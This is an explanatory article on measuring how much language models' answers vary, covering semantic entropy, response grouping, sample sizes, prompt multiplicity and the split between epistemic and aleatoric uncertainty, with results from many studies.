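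A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it still endorses their own explanation. In one example, the first statement is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators chose neutral because the maximum price can't be inferred from the minimum, and all four later endorsed their explanations. A third chose entailment, but all four later rejected the explanation for it. The fourth chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5, then later rejected that explanation. Contradiction therefore counts as an error, even though two of the other three annotators thought the explanation for it made sense.

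| | Distinct labels | Labels per pair | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Keeping labels their authors still endorsed | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Keeping labels that most other annotators endorsed | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's alpha is read like Fleiss' kappa, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. By the authors' own later judgments, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from mistakes, but plenty remained after these were removed. The rise in agreement is less informative than it looks, especially in the last row, because removing labels that other people reject is bound to make the remaining ones agree more.

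Counting votes would have been a poor substitute for the two-round test. An earlier project had collected 100 people's labels for each pair. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of those people had chosen them, only 35 of the top 100 were errors by the two-round test. Ranking by how few endorsements the other three annotators gave put 47 errors in the top 100. An unpopular label is more likely than average to be a mistake, but there is often a defensible reason for it.

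The rule's obvious weakness is that someone can stand by a bad explanation. Annotators endorsed 92 of their own explanations for the "neutral" label even though most of their colleagues rejected them. The procedure can't establish who was right in those cases. It shows which labels people will defend on reflection, which is evidence, but not proof, of what a competent judge would accept.

### What forcing a single choice does

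VariErr let annotators choose more than one label, but many evaluations don't. This matters when developers use one language model to rate another's output and check the rating model by comparing its ratings with people's. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied *rating indeterminacy*, their term for when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. They compared forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one, with "response sets", where the rater marks every rating that seems reasonable.

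Here is an invented example, with a borderline comment that might or might not be toxic:

| | Would accept "toxic" | Would accept "not toxic" | Picks "toxic" if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Model B matches the people's forced choices perfectly, and model A matches them very poorly. But A's judgments about which ratings are acceptable match the people's exactly, and only its choice differs when it must pick one. One measure that Guerdan and colleagues recommend adds up the squared differences between the model's acceptance rates and the people's. It is 0 for A and $(1-0.2)^2+(1-0.8)^2=0.68$ for B.

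Forced choices can also change a decision about the comment itself. Suppose 40% of raters pick "toxic" and 60% pick "not toxic". Let $\beta$ be the share of the second group who would have accepted "toxic" as well. If $\beta$ is 0.3, the share of all raters who would accept "toxic" is

$$0.4+0.3\times0.6=0.58$$

A company that removes comments when at least half of raters would accept "toxic" should remove this comment, but would leave it up if it relied on the forced choices. The forced choices alone don't determine $\beta$, so the share of raters who would accept "toxic" could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

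Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The models varied widely in how they resolved indeterminacy. When they rated the fluency of summaries, for example, $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. Models chosen by their forced-choice agreement with people performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. On the fluency task, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis added 0.28 to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

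The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for the human $\beta$ instead of measuring it, and the 31% figure depends on those values. The models are also old, so the rankings matter less than the mechanism, which would affect any model that resolves borderline cases differently from people.

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when more than one rating seems right, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that isn't possible, researchers can ask raters for response sets, which list every rating that seems right. Collecting both single ratings and response sets for just 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

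Both this method and VariErr's start from a short list of options. A model that writes free text has no such list, so researchers first have to decide which of its responses count as the same answer.

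## Measuring how much a model's responses vary

The usual way to measure how much a model's responses vary is to send it the same prompt several times, group the responses by meaning, count how many are in each group, and summarise the counts. Grouping the responses is the hardest step.

Each request needs a fresh conversation, because a model that receives its earlier answers as context may repeat them. The model version, temperature and any standing instructions should also stay the same. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran a 44-question questionnaire about a scientific paper through the model DeepSeek eight times and scored how similar the answers were for all 28 pairs of runs. Average similarity varied little between pairs of runs (0.63 to 0.70) but a lot between questions. Factual questions, such as the paper's reference, averaged 0.92, and descriptive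 questions about its data averaged 0.75. A figure for how much a model varies is therefore hard to interpret without the list of prompts used.

### Grouping responses by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups responses by two-way entailment, which treats two responses as having the same meaning if each implies the other. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" therefore go in the same group. "Einstein was a physicist" and "Einstein was a physicist who played the violin" go in different groups because the first doesn't imply the second.

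A small model trained for natural language inference makes the comparisons. It reads the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement that could imply anything. Each new response joins a group if it matches one of the group's members, and otherwise starts a new one. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 responses by hand, the method was correct about 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage.

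Those answers were short, and the method can overstate variation in longer ones. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes asking a model for the capital of Australia and getting several responses that correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. "Canberra" doesn't imply those details, so the method put the responses in different groups, and the measured variation was near its maximum even though almost all of them gave the same capital. The remedy was to extract the short answer from each response and group those answers instead.

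A popular alternative is to convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and group responses whose embeddings are close. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) recommends this because embeddings stay close when an answer includes a harmless addition, such as "like humans and dogs" in an answer about mammals. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested entailment and embeddings on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Pairs of correct answers of very different lengths scored only 0.29 on average for entailment, which therefore tends to separate answers that belong together. Embeddings tend to group answers that contradict each other, since pairs that were identical except for the key fact scored 0.91 for embedding similarity.

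Hoche and colleagues trained a better comparison model using pairs of correct answers as examples of the same meaning, and pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer as examples of different meanings. This assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which holds for questions about capitals but not for "Name a desert animal", where "camel" and "scorpion" are both correct. The method would need different training data for prompts like that.

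In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared automatic groupings of GPT-4o-mini's responses with a person's, using questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". Where the responses differed in meaning, two-way entailment agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs, and embeddings on 66% to 82%, depending on the settings.

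Responses that don't answer the question also need a grouping rule. In an audit of 100 questions, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that entailment grouping was 94% accurate and that most errors came from putting different ways of saying "I don't know" in separate groups.

A classifier may also label responses A and B as equivalent in meaning, and B and C as equivalent, but not A and C, even though the third equivalence follows from the first two. *HEDGE* (2025) puts all three in one group. Kuhn and colleagues compare each response with a single member of each group, which can put A and C in different groups, and the result may depend on which response came first. It's worth reading some of the groups before trusting any number calculated from them.

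### Summarising the groups

Suppose a model responds ten times to "Write about a famous physicist", and writes about Einstein five times, Feynman three times and Curie twice. The simplest summary is *within-model agreement*, the share of responses that give the most common answer. Here it is 5/10, or 0.5.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two different responses, picked at random, are in the same group. If group $i$ contains $n_i$ of the $n$ responses, it is

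$$\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}=\frac{5\times4+3\times2+2\times1}{10\times9}=\frac{28}{90}\approx0.31$$

This is one minus the measure of language diversity from the example of continents X and Y, except that it never compares a response with itself.

*Semantic entropy* measures how unpredictable the group is. If $p_i$ is the share of responses in group $i$, it is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

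which comes to $0.5\times1+0.3\times1.74+0.2\times2.32$, or about 1.49 bits. It is 0 if every response has the same meaning, and 1 bit if the responses split evenly between two meanings. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of groups, here $2^{1.49}\approx2.8$. In other words, the responses are as varied as if there were 2.8 equally common physicists.

An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows how grouping affects entropy. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers mean the same thing, so they are grouped and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. (The paper's figures are 0.94 and 0.33 because it uses natural logarithms.) Kuhn and colleagues took these probabilities from the model itself. Many commercial services don't reveal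 them, but McCabe and colleagues found that counting the responses in each group gives almost the same distribution.

The Vendi score avoids sorting responses into groups. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts it from ecologists' measures of how many species a habitat effectively contains. The calculation starts from a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of responses, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

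$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi Score runs from 1, when all the responses are identical, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. If responses about the same physicist count as identical and all others as completely different, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is again 2.8. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that the score matches the ecologists' number in general. Its advantage is that it can also account for partial similarity. If the essays on Einstein and Feynman count as half alike because both men were theorists, the score drops to about 2.5. Its disadvantage is that the similarities usually come from embeddings, which have the weakness that Hoche and colleagues found.

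The measures can disagree about which set of responses is more varied:

| Sizes of the groups | Within-model agreement | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.49 | 2.8 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 2.16 | 4.5 |

The last two rows have the same within-model agreement, although one model wrote about three physicists and the other about six. Within-model agreement is still the easiest figure to explain to someone who wants to know how often they would get the usual answer.

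### How many runs are enough

A model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time will look unanimous in five runs with probability

$$0.8^5+0.2^5\approx0.33$$

So someone who runs a prompt five times has a one in three chance of wrongly concluding that the model always gives the same answer. With twenty runs, the chance is about 1%.

Rarer responses take more runs to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a response at least once, it takes 14 runs if the model gives it 20% of the time, 59 if 5% of the time, and 299 if 1% of the time. The same calculation applies to a developer reading outputs to find a violated requirement. Measuring how common a response is takes more runs than noticing that it exists. If the model gives a response 50% of the time, ten runs can easily show anything from 20% to 80%, and a hundred runs narrow that only to about 40% to 60%.

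Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they happen to catch. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a simple case. If there are $K$ equally common types, the chance of missing a particular one in $n$ draws is $(1-1/K)^n$. With ten types and ten draws, that chance is about 35%, so on average three or four types will be missing.

The best clue to what is missing is the number of groups that turned up exactly once. If many did, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. Let $k$ be the number of groups seen in $n$ responses, and $f_1$ the number seen only once. The Good–Turing method, which dates from 1953, estimates that the unseen groups have a combined probability of $f_1/n$. McCabe and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the total number of groups:

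$$\frac{k}{1-f_1/n}=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

If ten responses fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, no group has only one response, so the estimate is three groups. If they fall into groups of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate is $60/5=12$, twice the number of groups observed. The estimate tends to be too low if some groups are much rarer than others, and it is undefined if all the responses are different, because the formula then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate based on entailment scores.

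Missing groups also make the entropy estimate too low. McCabe and colleagues tested this with five models on four sets of questions, treating the entropy from 100 responses as the true value. Estimates from ten responses, a common number in this research, were too low on average. Correcting for unseen groups brought the estimates closer to the true value for all 20 combinations of model and question set. The correction can overshoot, as it did on three questions where a very rare answer appeared among the first ten. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, but the bias is a mathematical property of small samples and doesn't depend on the model.

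Splitting paraphrases into separate groups raises the estimated entropy, while using too few runs can lower it. A study with ten runs and a strict entailment test could get a plausible figure because the two errors happened to cancel.

### Reruns, rewordings and different models

Repeating the same prompt measures only the variation between reruns. Rewording the prompt or switching to another model can also change the answer, and if a study mixes these sources together, researchers can't tell where the variation came from.

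Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, kept them apart. They put ten questions from an international survey of values, such as how important God is, to 12 models. For each model and question, they measured the standard deviation over ten reruns ($\sigma_{\text{seed}}$) and over 30 versions of the instructions ($\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$). They then compared these with the standard deviation between the models' average answers ($\sigma_{\text{culture}}$):

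$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

If this ratio is above 1, asking a model once isn't a reliable way to tell it from the average model. It was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question. The test is rough because the 30 versions weren't pure paraphrases but varied in tone from friendly to combative, and because adding the two standard deviations overstates their combined effect. Both problems raise the ratio. The settings for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its ratios by removing all variation between its reruns.

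Rewording may matter less for open-ended requests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used 30 such prompts with four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 responses per version from each of 42 models. The average embedding similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same wording and 0.781 between responses to different wordings. The gap is small, but responses with similarities this high may still disagree, since contradictory answers can score 0.91 with some embeddings.

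Models can differ greatly even when they all read the same text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored a set of texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts.

Two studies can also report different agreement figures for identical behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reran models on the same simulated financial data and recorded a yes-or-no conclusion each time. With Opus, all three runs agreed on 80% of the samples in one condition and 85% in the other, but the chance that any two runs disagreed was 12%. These figures are consistent because when three yes-or-no answers aren't unanimous, two of the three pairs disagree, so pairwise disagreement is always two thirds of the share of samples without unanimity.

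### How a steady average can hide changing answers

Developers often check whether rewording matters by looking at a model's accuracy on a set of test questions, but accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. For example, a model could score 35% with each wording but answer different questions correctly each time.

Ganesh (2025) introduced the term *prompt multiplicity* in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* to describe prompts that produce similar overall performance but different answers to individual questions. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measures it on multiple-choice questions in two ways. "Ambiguity", which here does not refer to unclear wording, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. Self-consistency is measured for a single question and is the chance that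 two randomly chosen versions of the prompt lead to the same answer.

They tested 16 models on eight sets of questions. For the medical set, Med-HALT, the versions differed only in the order of the answer options:

| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Questions whose answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 points | 31.0% |

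Llama 2 and Llama 3 had nearly the same accuracy, and reordering the answer options hardly changed it. But the reordering changed Llama 2's answers to most of the questions, about twice as many as for Llama 3. Llama 2's accuracy stayed about the same because it gained roughly as many correct answers as it lost.

All 16 models predate 2025, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models. The share of questions whose answer changes also depends on how many versions of the prompt the researchers try, because each new version is another chance to get a different answer. If a model departs from its usual answer on 5% of versions, trying 20 versions would produce at least one different answer for about 64% of questions. Self-consistency doesn't have this problem, so it is better for comparing studies.

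The pattern also appears when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling turned off. People judged that 92–98% of a sample of the paraphrases had exactly the same meaning as the original questions. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 percentage points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the paraphrases differed from the result for the original wording, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. For the factual questions, these results included declining to answer, so not every change was between right and wrong.

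Letting a model look things up can add another source of variation. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, accuracy improved, but many answers that had been consistently wrong became inconsistent. Different wordings of the same question had retrieved different passages.

### Lists that change from run to run

Many people now use AI systems that search the web to find products, places and advice, and companies pay to track whether these systems mention them. The responses are often ranked lists, so asking the same question again can change which items appear, their order, or both.

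In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured this variation with 200 prompts that called for lists, divided equally between products, health, science, general facts and local questions. In July 2026 they sent each prompt to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for 60,000 responses in all. Two responses to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time.

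To compare the items regardless of order, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.60, the score for two eight-item lists that share six items. Of the 1,200 combinations of prompt, system and country, 315 gave the same first item all 50 times, but only 65 always gave the same list.

The lists of websites that such systems cite seem to be even less stable. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, describes *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of four systems over 45 days. The cited sources in that study had a Jaccard index of only about 0.34 to 0.42 from day to day, and repeats within 24 hours gave similar values. The study suggested seven or eight runs per prompt. Martinez treats this number as a starting point, not a standard, because it comes from a small set of Swiss queries with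 at most ten runs each.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that whether eight runs are enough to identify the most common first item depends on how far it leads the runner-up. When the lead was at least 40 percentage points, as it was in about seven out of ten cases, eight runs almost always identified it. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it 51% of the time and 25 runs only 60%.

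It takes many runs to tell which of two items a model puts first more often when their rates are close. If one product comes first in 45% of responses and another in 40%, then by a rough calculation it takes about 900 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the first product lead the count. In such cases, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recommend reporting how often each item comes first instead of naming a winner.

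Lists from different systems differed more than repeated lists from the same system. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top of the list, two responses from the same system scored 0.69 on average, and two from different systems scored 0.51. The gap was more than twice as wide for the prompts with the least stable answers as for those with the most stable. Sometimes each system was consistent but the systems disagreed, which rerunning a single system would not reveal. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity gave the same three other sports in all 100 of its responses.

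Differences between prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts the researchers wrote got more stable answers than prompts from existing collections, which included real users' questions. A company that tests a system only with questions its staff wrote may therefore underestimate how much the answers vary for its customers.

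## How multiplicity differs from uncertainty about the correct answer

Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model which side won the Battle of Naseby, and it answers "the Royalists" half the time and "the Parliamentarians" the other half. When repeatedly asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, it gives the same two answers in the same proportions. Semantic entropy, which measures how unpredictable a response's meaning is, equals 1 bit in both cases. But Parliament won at Naseby, so half the answers to the first prompt are wrong, while all the answers to the second are right.

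Developers often use variation between runs to catch mistakes. If a model's answers contradict each other, they are probably unreliable, so the system can withhold the response or send it to a person to check. This would be sensible for the Naseby question but would discard correct answers to the question about factions.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a model's lack of knowledge about the correct answer, as with Naseby. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is uncertainty that better knowledge would not remove. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin. No amount of extra training would let a model improve on a 50% prediction of heads. Many papers also count ambiguity and multiple valid answers as aleatoric.

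The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu et al., 2023) suggests giving the model more knowledge when its epistemic uncertainty is high and making the question more specific when the aleatoric uncertainty is high.

The textbook way to separate them is to train several versions of a model on the same data, from different random starting points, and compare their answers. Let $x$ be the prompt, $Y$ the answer and $\theta$ the version of the model. The entropy of all the versions' answers pooled together splits into two parts:

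$$H(Y\mid x)=I(Y;\theta\mid x)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid x,\theta)\big]$$

The last term is the average entropy of a single version's answers, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The term before it, the mutual information, measures how much the versions disagree with each other. Researchers usually interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, on the assumption that versions that have learned the truth will agree, while versions that haven't will make different errors.

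This interpretation can fail when several answers are valid. Suppose one version always answers "Royalists" and the other always answers "Parliamentarians". Each version has an entropy of 0, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 1 bit, so the formula attributes the whole bit to disagreement. That is correct for Naseby, because one version is wrong. But the formula gives the same result for the question about factions, where both versions are always right. The interpretation can also fail in the other direction. If neither version has learned anything about Naseby and both split their answers evenly, they don't disagree, so the whole bit counts as aleatoric, even though a history book would remove the uncertainty.

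The concepts themselves also fit awkwardly. A fair coin comes up heads half the time, so a model has a true distribution to learn, but no fact determines how often it should answer "camel" when asked to "Name a desert animal". If a prompt omits which country the user means, the user has to name it, because better knowledge of the world won't help. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) therefore treats gaps in a model's knowledge, multiple valid answers and unclear questions as separate sources of uncertainty.

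Training many versions of a large model also costs too much. According to *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), nobody has a workable way to estimate the mutual information for models of this size. Hou and colleagues avoided the training by showing ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treating each set as a different version of the model. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions, so it did not distinguish them.

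Comparing models from different families is more promising, at least for catching errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that, in the 5% of cases where a model's own uncertainty was lowest, disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A second model can therefore expose a confident mistake that rerunning the first would miss, but two models can also disagree when neither is wrong, for example because each has named a different faction.

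### Why variation predicts errors when one answer is right

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy as a way to predict errors, and it can work well. Hou and colleagues tested it with GPT-3.5 on 200 school-level maths problems and 200 questions that people had typed into a search engine. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50% if entropy did not help predict errors. It was 88% for the maths problems but only 64% for the search engine questions.

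Part of the reason may be that many search queries have more than one right answer. The queries came from a collection called Natural Questions. In 2020, other researchers used it to build AmbigQA, which records the different readings of each question and the answer to each. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that these researchers found over half the questions ambiguous. One ambiguous question asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, which is granite in the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

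Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the number of right answers matters. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers with different meanings, and $p^*$ the true distribution. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)=H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The first part, the entropy of the true distribution, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. They define this as the epistemic uncertainty. If there is only one right answer $y^*$, the first part is 0 and the second is $-\log_2 p(y^*)$. A model that gives the right answer half the time then has 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, and one that gives it an eighth of the time has 3 bits.

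When only one answer is right, high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability over many answers can't assign much to any of them, including the right one.

Low entropy comes with a weaker guarantee, because a model can be consistently wrong. But a model that does well on average can't be consistently wrong very often. Suppose the entropy is below 0.286 bits, which means that one answer has at least 95% of the probability. Suppose also that the model is this confident on 80% of questions, and that its average loss, the average of $-\ln p(y^*)$ over all questions, is 0.2. Tomov and colleagues prove that the share of these confident answers that are right is then at least

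$$1-\frac{0.2}{0.8\times\ln 20}\approx0.92$$

*Position*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in language models, argues that most current methods measure only whether a model's responses are consistent with each other, and so can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

### Why the guarantees fail when several answers are right

Both guarantees depend on there being one right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that without this assumption, a model's epistemic uncertainty can't be determined from its output distribution. For any output distribution over $K$ answers, one possible true distribution makes the epistemic uncertainty 0 and another makes it at least $\log K$. In the two Civil War questions, where $K=2$, the model's distribution is the same, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0 for the factions, if the true split is even, and 1 bit for Naseby.

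It follows that no formula can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty using only the output distribution. The paper shows that disagreement between versions of a model can't distinguish them either. The proof assumes that the possible answers form a fixed list and that a true distribution over them exists. It doesn't rule out methods that use other information, such as the wording of the question. For example, the wording of "Name one of the two main factions" shows that it has two right answers.

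To test this on real models, they needed questions with a known true distribution of answers. They took AmbigQA and MAQA, a 2025 collection of questions with several correct answers, and estimated the distributions from how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The resulting datasets are called MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions). Estimates from two other large text collections were similar.

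They then checked how often each measure correctly identified which of two questions had the higher epistemic uncertainty. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover base and instruction-tuned versions of three models:

| Measure | TriviaQA (treated as having one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
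| A small network trained on the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On MAQA\*, disagreement among models was useless and semantic entropy was nearly useless. Scores on AmbigQA\* were a little better, probably because one answer has almost all the probability for many of its questions. The true contrast with TriviaQA may be larger, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues report that about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are also ambiguous.

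From the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 to the largest, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know any of the right answers, so the variation in their answers comes from ignorance. Larger models know more of the right answers, so variation is a poorer sign of what they don't know.

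The experiment's weak point is that it defines the truth by Wikipedia's frequencies. Wikipedia mentions Elsa about twice as often as Anna, but that doesn't mean a model should name Elsa twice as often. Under this definition, a model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% has about 1.3 bits of epistemic uncertainty. That is more than the uncertainty of a model that guesses the winner at Naseby, even though the first model never gives a wrong answer. The near-random scores show that entropy doesn't track a model's distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, but they don't show whether it predicts wrong answers.

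According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, MAQA reached the more hopeful conclusion that entropy and consistency remain good measures of a model's uncertainty on questions with several answers. But Tomov and colleagues point out that its experiment asked models to list all the valid answers at once. "Name both factions" has only one complete answer, so a model that knows it will give the same list each time, and variation is again a sign of ignorance.

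### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* tests whether measures of uncertainty predict wrong answers, and compares different versions of the same question so that the subject matter stays the same. The question about Civil War factions is one of its examples. The researchers started with 592 questions from MAQA and had GPT-5 write three versions of each. One version had a single right answer, one had several, and one left out something essential. Here is a set adapted from the instructions they gave GPT-5, with the middle version added for illustration:

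| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| One right answer | Which officially recognised Indian language is Indo-Aryan and spoken mainly in the Jammu region? (Dogri) |
| Several right answers | Name an Indo-Aryan language that India officially recognises. |
| Unclear | Which Indo-Aryan language, spoken mainly in that region, does India officially recognise? |

The paper calls the last version ambiguous, although its problem is missing information. Graduate students checked every question and rewrote many. GPT-5 had the most trouble with the unclear versions, of which the students edited 218 and rejected 26. This left 539 complete sets of three.

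Five models answered the questions: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The researchers applied 16 measures of uncertainty to the answers. Some use token probabilities, some use the consistency of repeated answers, and some combine the two. One is the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. GPT-5 marked the answers. It counted a response to an unclear question as correct only if the response asked for clarification, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. A person who marked 450 of the responses agreed with GPT-5 at least 98% of the time on each version.

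To score a measure, the researchers discarded answers in order, starting with the most uncertain, and tracked the average quality of those that remained. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{measure}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

A measure that discards answers at random scores 0, and one that discards all the wrong answers first scores 1. These are the averages over the five models for four of the measures:

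| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density (how much probability lies close in meaning to the model's main answer) | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Probability of the exact response | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

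All 16 measures did worse on average in every column after the first. When several answers were right, the score for semantic entropy fell by about a quarter, and the score for stated confidence fell by more than half.

The averages don't show how results differed between small and large models. With Llama 3.1 8B, four of the measures did slightly better when there were several right answers, and with Qwen 2.5 14B seven did. With Llama 3.3 70B, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one valid answer and keep giving it, while a large one knows several and switches between them. This fits the results for Gemma on MAQA\*.

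The score for GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855, easily the best for that model, to 0.295. This drop is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4.1 made only 28 mistakes on the questions with one right answer and 44 on those with several, and the score depends on where those mistakes rank. The overall pattern is more reliable, since it holds on average for every measure.

When a question has several right answers, a model looks more uncertain than it should. If a model asked to name a desert animal divides its probability equally among ten correct answers, each has a probability of 10%. A measure that uses this probability as confidence gives "camel" a confidence of 10%, although it is certain to be correct. Consistency measures have the same problem because the ten answers differ in meaning.

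Unclear questions have the opposite effect. The models usually picked one interpretation and stuck to it, so their answers looked confident and consistent. Measured uncertainty was lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and Llama 3.1 8B did so most often, for 19 of the 539 questions. The instructions probably discouraged clarifying questions, because they required a one-sentence reply containing only the answer.

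The researchers also tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with the five measures that don't need token probabilities. All five measures did worse when several answers were right. For GPT-5.6, the score for counting different meanings among the responses fell from 0.340 to −0.029, so discarding answers at random would have worked slightly better.

### Telling open questions from closed ones

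If variation means different things for different questions, knowing whether a question is ambiguous should help predict errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one program to predict errors on ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and sent each question to the appropriate program. Information about ambiguity improved error prediction for all the model families and datasets they tried. For some measures, the gain exceeded 10 points on a 100-point version of the score used in *Why Don't You Know?*.

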